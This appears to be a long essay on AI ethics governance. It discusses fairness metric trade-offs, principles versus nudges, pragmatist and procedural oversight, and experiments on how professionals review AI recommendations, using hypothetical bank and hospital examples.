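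Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this has to happen. If p is the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

When precision and miss rate are equal, only the first factor can differ, and it is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Better programming can't remove the gap while the base rates differ, unless the tool never flags a good borrower at all. The bank can equalise any two of the three quantities, but the third will then differ:

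| What the bank makes equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and miss rate (30%) | False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| False positive rate (4.4%) and miss rate (30%) | Precision | 94% | 80% |
| False positive rate (4.4%) and precision (80%) | Miss rate | 82.5% | 30% |

The second option requires a tool that predicts better for group A than the present one. Under the third, the bank would lend to most of the people in group A who will default, which is bad for the bank and often for the borrowers. Some people would instead want the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova thinks that standard suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

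This choice has already caused a dispute over COMPAS, the tool at issue in *Loomis*. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

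A commitment to fairness doesn't settle such a dispute, because someone still has to decide how bad it is to punish a person who would have done no harm, compared with missing one who would. Testing what share of creditworthy applicants the bank refuses in each type of employment means choosing the false positive rate over the other measures, even though it seemed the obvious way to apply the bank's policy.

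Still, Munn goes too far in calling such principles meaningless. If a tool has lower precision, a higher miss rate and a higher false positive rate for one group, it is unfair on all three measures. This may be true for self-employed borrowers like the carpenter, because the training data included few of them. Collecting more data on them could reduce errors for that group without making predictions worse for anyone else, so the bank should do it even if people disagree about what "fair" means.

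### Principles as a starting point

Elizabeth Seger, who defends principlism in AI governance, accepts that principles are too general to guide a developer directly. She shares the worry about "ethics washing", in which organisations publish principles to look trustworthy without changing anything. But she thinks principles are useful as a starting point for discussion. For example, "do no harm" doesn't settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die, but debating how it applies can produce a more exact rule.

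Her less familiar argument is that principles can change a profession's culture. Doctors once worked by the maxim "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for autonomy helped to change that. A doctor who has absorbed this principle makes sure that patients understand their treatment, whereas one who hasn't may do only what the consent rules require. Seger therefore wants principles alongside enforceable rules, to guide staff where no rule applies and to make them more willing to follow the rules that do.

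Critics can also hold an organisation to its stated principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before launch, and treat failure to meet them as a risk. If a bank has a fairness policy, an employee who finds that its system wrongly refuses many self-employed people can point out that the bank has already promised to prevent this. Without the policy, she would have to persuade managers that the problem matters.

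This defence answers the charge of meaninglessness well enough, since people can argue productively about a principle before they agree on what it requires. They can also follow a method for working out what it requires. For military uses of AI, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) describes a three-step process in which an independent board of people with different interests turns principles into specific criteria.

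The charge of isolation is harder to answer. Seger's cultural effect depends on people who discuss the principles often and disapprove of colleagues who ignore them, and Munn complains that the industry has too few such people. Medicine changed its culture amid scandals, new laws and professional discipline, so its history is weak evidence that a list of principles can start such a change without those pressures. There is little left to argue about on toothlessness, because Seger also wants enforceable rules. In effect, she argues that rules work better with principles than without them, which is plausible, but argument can't settle it.

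### How nudges work

Nudges seem to avoid this debate, because a designer can change what people do without persuading them of anything. The best-known kind is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Changing a default takes effort, so a project template that reports error rates by type of employment will usually keep doing so. *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace* (Ruehle, 2023) cites research in which defaults worked even on people who knew about them.

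Designers can also make information more salient, as the yellow label does, so that a busy clerk is more likely to notice it. They can change the friction, or effort, involved in an action. If the clerk has to write a report after every override, replacing the report with a single click makes overriding easier. Nudges can also draw on social norms. A clerk who learns that most colleagues open the bank statements before approving a refusal may start to do the same.

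Levy and Facciani, two behavioural researchers, argue that technology companies use nudges expertly on customers but ignore them when it comes to their own ethical standards. They want to make ethical work the easiest option for developers. Their model is the painted line that divides two-way traffic, which spread around the world from Britain after 1918 and quickly made driving safer.

But drivers coming towards each other all want to avoid a crash, so the line only has to help them do what they already want. Nudges generally depend on people having a motive like this. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines*, a review of trials with clinicians, even defines nudges as ways to encourage behaviour that fits a person's own values. Staff at a bank may instead have reasons to ignore problems, such as a bonus for launching on time.

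Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, distinguish two explanations for why a problem persists. On the "good faith" view, everyone would like to fix it but doesn't know how. On the "conflictual" view, some people benefit from the problem and resist any solution. Tobacco companies, for example, fought taxes and smoking bans for decades after the evidence of harm was clear. A reminder can help a developer who forgot to test the system on self-employed applicants, but it will do much less if the developer's manager knows about the problem and wants to launch anyway.

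Nudging also depends on somebody already knowing the right answer. Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin, in *Beyond the Brave New Nudge*, object that managers who nudge staff towards ethical behaviour treat the correct choice as evident. The fairness arithmetic shows that this can hide a difficult choice, because whoever designs the bank's template has to decide whether it reports precision, miss rates or false positive rates. If developers then work only to improve the reported number, the designer has decided for them what fairness means, possibly without noticing.

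### Missing knowledge and missing authority

A prompt works best on someone who could already do the right thing and only needs reminding. *Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies a psychological model to data scientists. In this model, behaviour depends on capability (including knowledge and skill), opportunity (outside circumstances that help or hinder) and motivation. Designers should find out which of these is missing before choosing a remedy. If people are poorly trained, for example, they need better training. The paper offers a framework and possible interventions but doesn't test them.

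Suppose the bank's release form has a question about whom the system could harm. The developer who fills it in may not know that the system misreads irregular incomes. If she knows, she may be unable to measure the effect because the data don't record how applicants earn their living. If she can measure it and finds a serious gap, she may have no authority to delay the launch. The bank would have to address the first problem with training, the second with better data and the third by giving her the power to say no. A nudge may draw attention to a risk, but it can't give anyone what Sterz and colleagues, writing about reviewers, call causal power.

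The yellow label on the clerk's screen has a similar limit. It warns that any score may be wrong but doesn't identify which ones are, so it may just make her more suspicious of every recommendation. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the label raises the share of wrong recommendations she corrects from 40% to 50% and the share of correct ones she overrides from 2% to 4%. She corrects 10 more errors but introduces 18 more. A more useful label would point to something specific, such as "This applicant's income varies from month to month", but the bank can write that only if somebody has already worked out where the system goes wrong.

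People may also ignore the message or react against it. Two nudges in one hospital's prescribing software did not change which drug clinicians chose. *Implementation and Evaluation of Two Nudges in a Hospital's Electronic Prescribing System* suggests that clinicians may have clicked past the messages without reading them, failed to understand them or resented the interference.

### Changing people or changing the system

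Dong and colleagues think work on responsible data science pays too much attention to algorithms and too little to the people who build them. They compare purely technical fixes to making safer cigarettes instead of helping smokers quit. By contrast, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) warn in *The i-frame and the s-frame* against focusing too much on individuals. Policymakers in the i-frame treat a problem as the result of individual choices and try to help people choose better, while those in the s-frame change the rules, norms and institutions within which people choose. Chater and Loewenstein designed i-frame policies for years but now believe this emphasis was a mistake, partly because large trials of nudges have found only modest effects.

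A nudge may change behaviour a great deal but do little to fix the underlying problem. In a Swiss trial, more than 85% of individual customers who started on a more expensive green-energy tariff by default stayed on it for years. But the default didn't directly produce any extra green energy, and the existing supply went to different customers. Likewise, a clerk who heeds the label may protect the carpenter from a harmful decision without anyone retraining the system.

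Chater and Loewenstein's deeper worry is that the easy measure weakens support for the harder one. In one set of experiments, telling people about a possible green-energy nudge reduced their support for a carbon tax. Their support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. Managers who have added a label might likewise feel that they have dealt with the scoring system. This effect may not be large, however. The evidence comes mostly from environmental policy, and a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that people's green behaviour reduced their support for policy only slightly.

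Some critics, including nudge theory's founders, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, think the concern is misplaced or exaggerated. Others point out that a bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge. In 2022, Chater and Loewenstein accepted that the two approaches can work together, as when governments tax cigarettes and put gruesome labels on the packets. They take a stronger position in *It's on You* (2026), where they argue for rejecting nudge policies.

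That would be too sweeping for AI, where the two frames overlap. A nudge aimed at a developer works on an individual, but it can improve the system for every applicant. The s-frame criticism applies more strongly to the clerk's label, which the bank might use as a cheap substitute for fixing the model or reducing the clerk's workload.

### Nudging employees

Employees can't avoid nudges as easily as customers, who can often shop elsewhere, because they have to use their employer's software every day and changing jobs is hard. Ruehle worries that employers could manipulate staff by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, especially when software learns which kind of prompt works on which person. Staff may also come to mistake the employer's wishes for their own. For example, a ride-hailing app might show a driver who is logging off to see his family a message that two more rides would match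 last week's earnings, when he might prefer to go home if he had time to think. Ruehle considers such manipulation a form of domination if it is continual and employees can't prevent it.

Defenders of nudging reply that people reason badly in badly designed surroundings, so a good nudge supports their reasoning. Rozeboom (2021) argues in *How to Evaluate Managerial Nudges* that this reply confuses two ways of treating someone as rational. A manager can protect and improve an employee's ability to reason without recognising the employee's authority to decide. According to Ruehle, Rozeboom holds that an acceptable nudge must stay within what employees could reasonably expect when they took the job, and that employees must know enough about it to hold managers to account.

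The yellow label passes this test fairly easily, since the clerk can see it, understand its purpose and disagree with it. It is harder to defend a preselected "approve refusal" button, or a weekly message telling the clerk that she overrides the system more often than her colleagues. The objection to these is practical as well as ethical, because the bank employs her to judge the system's recommendations, and a nudge towards agreement makes her a less independent check.

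Friedland and colleagues fear that even well-meant nudges can weaken people's ability to make ethical decisions if employers rely on them heavily. They cite Israeli daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting children late. Late pickups nearly doubled, and the problem persisted after the fines ended, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could pay for. But a fine changes incentives, so this is only indirect evidence about nudges that leave incentives unchanged. Friedland and colleagues prefer "boosts", which train people to reflect. Chater and Loewenstein doubt that such training changes behaviour much.

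Ruehle would let employers keep nudging, but would require them to give reasons that the affected staff could share, and to let staff challenge those reasons, for instance through a works council. Employees might also help design nudges or switch some off. Harmless nudges, such as a default for black-and-white printing, would rarely need discussion. She thinks disclosure alone isn't enough, because a default can still influence people who know about it, and those who object may have no power to change it.

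Some evidence suggests that nudging and autonomy are compatible. In *Nudges can be both autonomy-preserving and effective*, van Roekel, Giurge and colleagues tested nudges to reduce email use in a survey experiment with 4,112 healthcare employees. But they measured how much autonomy the employees felt they had, which is different from having a say in how their employer influences them.

Ruehle admits that workplace discussions take time, that managers can dominate them, and that they often leave out other people a nudge affects. The last problem matters most for AI decisions. The bank's clerks might agree to a screen that helps them clear the queue faster, but they would then read the carpenter's application less carefully, and the carpenter has no seat on the works council.

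## Pragmatist and procedural ethics as alternatives

Someone has to decide what a principle such as fairness requires in a particular case, and a nudge works only once they have. Pragmatist ethics is mainly a view about how to make that decision. It treats a moral claim as a working hypothesis, which the people facing a problem test together and revise. Procedural approaches try to make decisions acceptable by requiring steps such as testing, audit and appeal, with a named person responsible for each. An organisation can adopt pragmatist ethics, a procedural approach or both.

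### Inquiry, fallibilism and meliorism

Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey developed pragmatism in the United States from the late nineteenth century. In a 1907 passage, James wrote that a pragmatist turns away from fixed principles and closed systems, and towards facts and action (quoted in Gillespie, Glăveanu and de Saint Laurent, *Pragmatism and Methodology*). In *Think like a pragmatist*, Bacon (2025) points out that the everyday sense of "pragmatist", someone who gets results, sometimes unscrupulously, is misleading about the philosophy.

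Peirce held that the meaning of an idea lies in its practical effects. On this view, a hospital's commitment to justice has no definite meaning until someone can say what staff will do differently because of it. *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics* (Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault, 2023) summarises Peirce's comparison of several ways to settle a belief. People can cling to what they have always believed, defer to an authority, deduce the belief from principles that seem self-evident, or, as Peirce preferred, form a hypothesis and test it by observation. A hospital board could go wrong in each of the first three ways, by keeping an old routine out of habit, trusting a vendor's brochure, or deriving a rule from the word "justice" without checking what the rule does to patients.

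Dewey applied the same method to ethics. Inquiry starts from a problematic situation, in which people's habits no longer work or their aims conflict. They work out what is wrong, propose a rule and think through what would happen if they followed it. Then they try the rule, examine the consequences, and keep, change or drop it. They may also change their aims, since people often discover what they must sacrifice for an aim only by pursuing it. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum contrast this kind of judgment with "reckoning", calculation in which goals and values are fixed inputs. They fear that people who confuse the two will let calculation replace judgment.

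Pragmatists are fallibilists: they think any belief may be wrong and should stay open to revision. But they want a specific reason before doubting a belief and think nobody can doubt everything at once, so they are not sceptics. They also tend towards meliorism, the belief that people can improve their situation by their own efforts, though success is not guaranteed. *What Do I Hope from Pragmatism?* (2022), an essay in the online magazine Erraticus, describes this as "trying to do a little better each day".

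### Should AI rank patients for follow-up?

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 heart patients a month and has enough nurses to phone 200 of them in their first week at home. The nurses use the discharge notes to choose whom to call. About 100 of the 1,000 get seriously worse at home, and the nurses call only 40 of those. A vendor offers an AI system that ranks patients by their risk of returning to hospital.

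A Deweyan inquiry would begin with the problem itself, before managers ask whether to buy the AI tool. The notes may be poor, or 200 calls may be too few whoever chooses them. Suppose the staff find that the notes are good but nobody has time to read them all. An AI ranking could help with that, so they propose a rule of calling the 200 patients with the highest scores. They also agree that the rule fails if it finds fewer of the patients who get worse, either overall or in any group that the staff have reason to worry about.

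Next, staff and patients think through what the rule would do. The system predicts returns to hospital, so a patient who gets worse but stays at home, perhaps because she can't take time off work, will get a low score. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) cites a real precedent from Obermeyer and colleagues, who found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans. The algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Correcting the bias would have nearly tripled the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illnesses.

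The hospital then runs the system silently for a few months, ranking patients while the nurses still choose whom to call. Staff have to find out how every patient fared, including those nobody called, or they will repeat the mistake of counting only people who came back. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients who got worse had thin medical records because they seldom saw a doctor. The AI list includes 60 of the 100 but only 9 of those 30, whereas the nurses called 12 of them. The rule therefore fails by the agreed criteria, so the staff reserve 40 calls for patients with thin records, let the nurses choose those patients, and test the revised rule.

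| How the hospital chooses 200 patients | Patients with thin records found (of 30) | Other patients found (of 70) | Total found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| AI ranking alone | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| AI ranking with 40 reserved calls | 14 | 42 | 56 |

Watson and colleagues borrow a term from economics, in which one option "Pareto dominates" another if it is better in at least one respect and no worse in any. The revised rule dominates the nurses' present method, so the evidence is enough to reject that method. But the revised rule doesn't dominate the plain AI ranking, which finds five fewer patients with thin records but nine more of the others. More data won't settle the choice between these two. This hospital's criteria ruled out the plain ranking, but a hospital that counted only the total number of patients found would have picked it.

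A fallibilist hospital would also set a date for repeating the test, and would check whether the calls prevent harm. It might also question the number of calls. In *Reconstructing Environmental Pragmatism*, Honnacker complains that environmental pragmatists have concentrated on effective problem-solving and neglected the way of life that causes the problems. She wants a broader meliorism. In the hospital, this would mean asking why there are only enough nurses for 200 calls, a question the hospital cannot answer by improving the ranking.

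### The social deficit of principles

Much of what the hospital had to find out concerned institutions and people's circumstances. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault argue that traditional moral philosophy concentrates on what an individual should choose and neglects the conditions that allow people to act well. They call this a social deficit. It becomes a "sociotechnical deficit" when people treat an AI system as a neutral tool and judge it apart from its social setting. They argue that principlism has this deficit, partly because it lacks the organisational structures that Mittelstadt also found missing.

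Their remedy is to make ethics a continuing, collective exercise that includes everyone with a stake, especially marginalised groups. One practical benefit is that patients who avoid the hospital could tell the staff why. This doesn't require discarding principles. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault would keep existing moral theories as tools, without making any of them the foundation for the rest.

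The criticism is more justified against short corporate codes than against principlism in general, because the principle of justice in medicine covers how institutions distribute care. Hearing everyone also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree.

In *Community-in-the-loop*, Häußermann and Lütge (2022) offer a way to handle such disagreement. They point out that even a perfectly fair AI system can be ethically problematic, because its use may bring different groups' values into conflict. They propose that the people affected weigh the costs and benefits and agree on rules for acceptable trade-offs. Unlike a human in the loop, this community would decide the terms on which an organisation may use the system. In the hospital, patients and nurses would decide whether to reserve the 40 calls, but they wouldn't check each month's ranking. They base their proposal on contractualism, which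 justifies rules by the agreement of the people who live under them, so the case for participation doesn't depend on pragmatism.

### The dispute over "sociotechnical pragmatism"

Watson and colleagues apply pragmatism to the public debate about AI, where they think two one-sided views dominate. The first, which they call sociotechnical dogmatism, is that technology drives progress and slowing it down is misguided. The second, sociotechnical scepticism, emphasises the harm that technology does. Its most radical supporters deny that there are any objective facts or values, and Watson and colleagues argue that this denial leaves reformers with no basis for calling one policy better than another. They propose "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means trying both technical fixes and institutional reforms and judging them by their results, preferably against public criteria chosen in advance.

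Their most useful argument is that AI should be compared with the available alternatives. A hospital that rejects the AI system still has to choose 200 patients somehow. The alternative is often a bureaucratic rule, such as calling everyone over 75, which can also be unfair. Watson and colleagues cite work by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers and school funding, where officials sort people into broad categories that hide differences in need. An American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, would have required organisations to describe their existing decision process and explain what an algorithm would add.

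Henrik Rydenfelt, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, replied in 2025 that sociotechnical pragmatism merges ethical questions with questions about what people can know, and that it leaves regulation reactive. He is sympathetic to pragmatism himself. His *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics* (Rydenfelt, 2023) argues that bioethics can gain from Peirce and Dewey's idea of resolving ethical issues through inquiry.

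The first criticism applies to how Watson and colleagues divide the debate. Green describes critics of police facial recognition who object on moral grounds and need not doubt the facts, but this division would class them as sceptics alongside people who deny that there are any facts. Watson and colleagues do distinguish mild sceptics from strong ones. But they also call opposition to AI "on principle" nonsensical in pragmatist terms, although they would oppose systems that people use for unethical purposes.

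A pragmatist might reply that pragmatism merges ethical and epistemic questions deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam, who helped revive pragmatism, saw rejecting a sharp division between facts and values as one of its main features. But facts, such as the hospital's figures, can bear on a moral choice without settling it. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault also reject the division, but accept that such distinctions can be useful for analysing particular situations. A pragmatist can therefore keep ethical and epistemic questions apart where it helps.

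The charge that regulation would be reactive is more serious, because an inquiry that begins only after something has gone wrong comes too late for the first victims. Watson and colleagues do support earlier measures, such as the AI Act's assessments before sale and internal audits to find risks before they cause harm. Dewey's method also includes imagining the consequences before acting, and the hospital's silent trial revealed the problem with thin records before any patient lost a call. Still, a call for "proportional" governance leaves open whether a company must prove that its system is safe before launch or critics must prove harm afterwards.

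### Procedures that need no pragmatist philosophy

Green puts the burden of proof on the public agency that wants to use an algorithm. He would stop relying on individual reviewers as the main protection and use what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify using the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses completely. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it must produce evidence that they can do the job. If no such evidence exists, it must run experiments before adopting the system, and it must keep monitoring the system after adoption. In the second stage, the public reviews the agency's justification, and the agency cannot adopt the system without democratic approval.

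Under this rule, officials in Wisconsin would have had to show that judges sentence better with COMPAS scores than without them. Pragmatists could welcome Green's proposal, but so could people who believe in absolute moral rights or in maximising welfare.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, takes a similar approach, using ideas from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may not deserve trust, and so include elections, courts and limited terms. Laux likewise assumes that the people who oversee AI may lack competence or have bad incentives, whether they influence a decision before it is final, like the hospital's nurses, or check it afterwards, like an auditor.

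Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions, which would work roughly as follows in the hospital. Managers would have to justify the system, test how well its overseers perform, and publish the results in a form lay people can understand. Patients could appeal, and might be able to sue a negligent overseer. Auditors would serve for limited periods, so that they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract. Groups would make some decisions, as juries do, and no oversight body could expand its powers unchecked.

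These principles can conflict. For example, rotation can remove auditors just as they become good at the job. Group decisions can reduce or increase errors, depending on the voting rule. The clerk in the loan example, with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%, turned 100 wrong decisions into 105. Suppose three such clerks judge every file independently and reverse a refusal only if at least two agree. They catch 35 of the 100 wrong refusals and wrongly override about 7 of the 900 right ones, which leaves about 71 wrong decisions. If any one of them could reverse a refusal, they would catch 78 but wrongly override 128, for a total of 150. Majority voting does better than a single clerk only because it produces fewer false overrides. This advantage would shrink if the clerks tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they all see the same score.

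Laux expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will improve competence. This limit is significant because a hospital's nurses may be honest, independent and accountable for their decisions but still unable to tell which patients the system has wrongly ranked low.

### When a problem counts as solved

An inquiry can go wrong if people choose a poor standard for calling the problem solved. Pratt (2025) raises this worry about politics in *Absolute Pragmatism*, asking whether pragmatism would accept any solution that calms fear and settles a troubled situation, even if it led to tyranny. In the hospital, managers might consider the problem solved when complaints stop, but complaints might stop only because the patients whom nobody calls don't know there is a list.

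Pragmatists often respond by appealing to fallibilism. Fennell argues in *Pragmatism and Post-Truth* that a fallibilist is not a relativist. Peirce, for example, took truth to be the view that inquirers would hold if they could inquire indefinitely. On that account, the hospital hasn't solved its problem if further investigation would show that the uncalled patients are getting worse. Pratt finds this appeal inadequate. It is at least hard to apply, because being willing to revise a rule doesn't settle how to revise it, and the hospital board can't wait for inquiry to end.

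Setting public criteria in advance is a more practical answer, since it stops managers from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. But someone still has to choose the criteria. The hospital's staff counted patients with thin records separately because they thought leaving them behind would be unjust.

Procedures also need a standard for judging outcomes. Laux thinks Green's demand for evidence works well where people agree on what counts as a good outcome, as they do about avoiding deaths and injuries. They agree less about fairness, where a written justification can create a false sense of certainty about values.

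### Capture, paperwork and power

Watson and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "fairwashing", in which a company picks a fairness measure after the fact to make its system look better. They also report concerns that audit firms may be too lenient with clients they want to keep. Similarly, an agency could write the justification Green proposes for a system it had already decided to buy. Rotating auditors, publishing test results and allowing appeals would make this harder. An outsider can ask whether the procedure has ever stopped or changed a system. If it hasn't, it may be just paperwork, although it could have discouraged people from proposing bad systems.

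Even an honest procedure takes time. In the hospital, the revised rule finds 16 more patients a month than the nurses' current method, so six months of public review would leave about 96 patients without a call they could have had. Watson and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where regulation can delay lifesaving treatment and it is often impossible to "err on the side of caution". A short review might be enough for a list of phone calls, which the hospital can easily change, but not for a system that decides who goes to prison.

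Those in charge also decide whom to consult, what to ask them and whether the answers are binding. Patients who can't leave work to see a doctor probably can't attend a weekday meeting about follow-up calls. Green regards participation as an open challenge for his own proposal. The hospital could choose patients by lot, as courts choose jurors, and pay them to attend. But if the developers have already decided what the system predicts, the patients may only be able to comment on details.

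A pragmatist can reply that excluding these patients makes the inquiry worse, because staff lose evidence that only the patients have. This is a good reason to invite them, but it gives them no power if managers don't. Pragmatist ethics therefore depends here on procedures that would give patients some power, such as a legal right to appeal or to approve a system before its adoption.

### What happens to principles

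Pragmatist ethics keeps principles but uses them to guide inquiry. The hospital staff's concern for justice led them to look at patients with thin records, and the trial showed the trade-offs of helping those patients. The staff used what they learned to set the rule about 40 reserved calls, which they couldn't have deduced from the word "justice". Repeated inquiries of this kind could build up the specific rules that Mittelstadt thinks AI lacks, and procedures could make those rules enforceable if someone has the authority to stop a launch.

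Some principles should also be harder to revise than others. Medical researchers don't reopen the requirement of consent whenever an experiment looks promising, because they know what happened when earlier researchers ignored it. A fallibilist can support firm rules, including Green's bans on some uses of AI, when experience suggests that people judge exceptions badly.

None of this shows that organisations working in a pragmatist or procedural way make fewer harmful decisions. Watson and colleagues argue mostly from examples, while Green and Laux argue from research on how oversight fails. Pragmatists in particular should want a direct test, such as comparing patients' outcomes at hospitals that run inquiries like this one with those at hospitals that only publish principles.

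## Experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations

Experiments can directly test whether a reviewer prevents harmful decisions. Participants in several recent experiments were professionals, including physicians and the kind of bank staff who might review a loan application.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

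The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

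Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI, which predicted performance without using gender or nationality. The other 477 got advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

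Despite this warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who chose without AI favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Automation bias explains only part of this, because the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grade was two steps higher for one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had. Instead they mixed it with their own preferences, which the researchers had asked about beforehand. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who stated a preference for one gender or nationality chose more applicants of that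 kind, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is good.

Reviewers who partly follow an AI's recommendations pass on some of its bias if it discriminates, and add some of their own if it is fair. In the loan example, a clerk who distrusts self-employed people might be slower to reverse a wrong refusal for the carpenter than for a salaried applicant, even if the bank had retrained its system to treat both alike. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases. This would at least let them see patterns that don't show up in a single decision.

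The payments make the result harder to interpret. The professionals earned more for picking high performers but nothing extra for being fair. In the researchers' own checks, the generic AI was about 92% accurate for lending and the fair one about 85%, because gender and nationality helped to predict how these applicants performed. Some professionals may therefore have knowingly followed the generic AI to earn more. But employers can create similar pressure. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

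### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Automation bias lowers the catch rate, while algorithm aversion raises the false override rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and in the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it, and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but they were not similarly better at accepting good advice.

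Pathologists also resisted most contradictory advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), but the advice they accepted was often wrong. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. A more accurate AI could have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Time pressure didn't change how often the pathologists accepted wrong advice (about 7% of assessments), but it made their errors larger.

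Results vary between experiments partly because many participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. All four that found none gave experts tasks like those in their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak evidence of automation bias. This suggests that some experiments exaggerate the problem, but physicians have also followed bad advice in trials designed around their own work.

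### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical resources. The recommendations were correct for 22 of the physicians, while the other 22 saw errors that the researchers had planted in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

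Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with correct advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

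Participants didn't have to use the AI's recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The physicians' training was much longer than a typical warning about automation bias, so the result is discouraging for laws that rely on reviewers' awareness. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because the trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested nudges to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

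Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that bad information from any source would lower physicians' scores. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook. It shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that physicians trust AI more than they would trust another adviser. It also had no group working without advice. An earlier experiment did measure clinicians' accuracy without advice. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced that accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living. Explaining the predictions reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

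The objection matters less for a hospital deciding whether a physician's review makes an AI system safe. Patients are no better off if a textbook would have misled the physician just as much. But if the problem isn't specific to AI, warnings about AI are probably a poor remedy, and hospitals might do better with methods that already help physicians question each other's diagnoses.

### Physicians who didn't learn that a label was wrong

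A reviewer might discover an AI's errors over time by seeing how its cases turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

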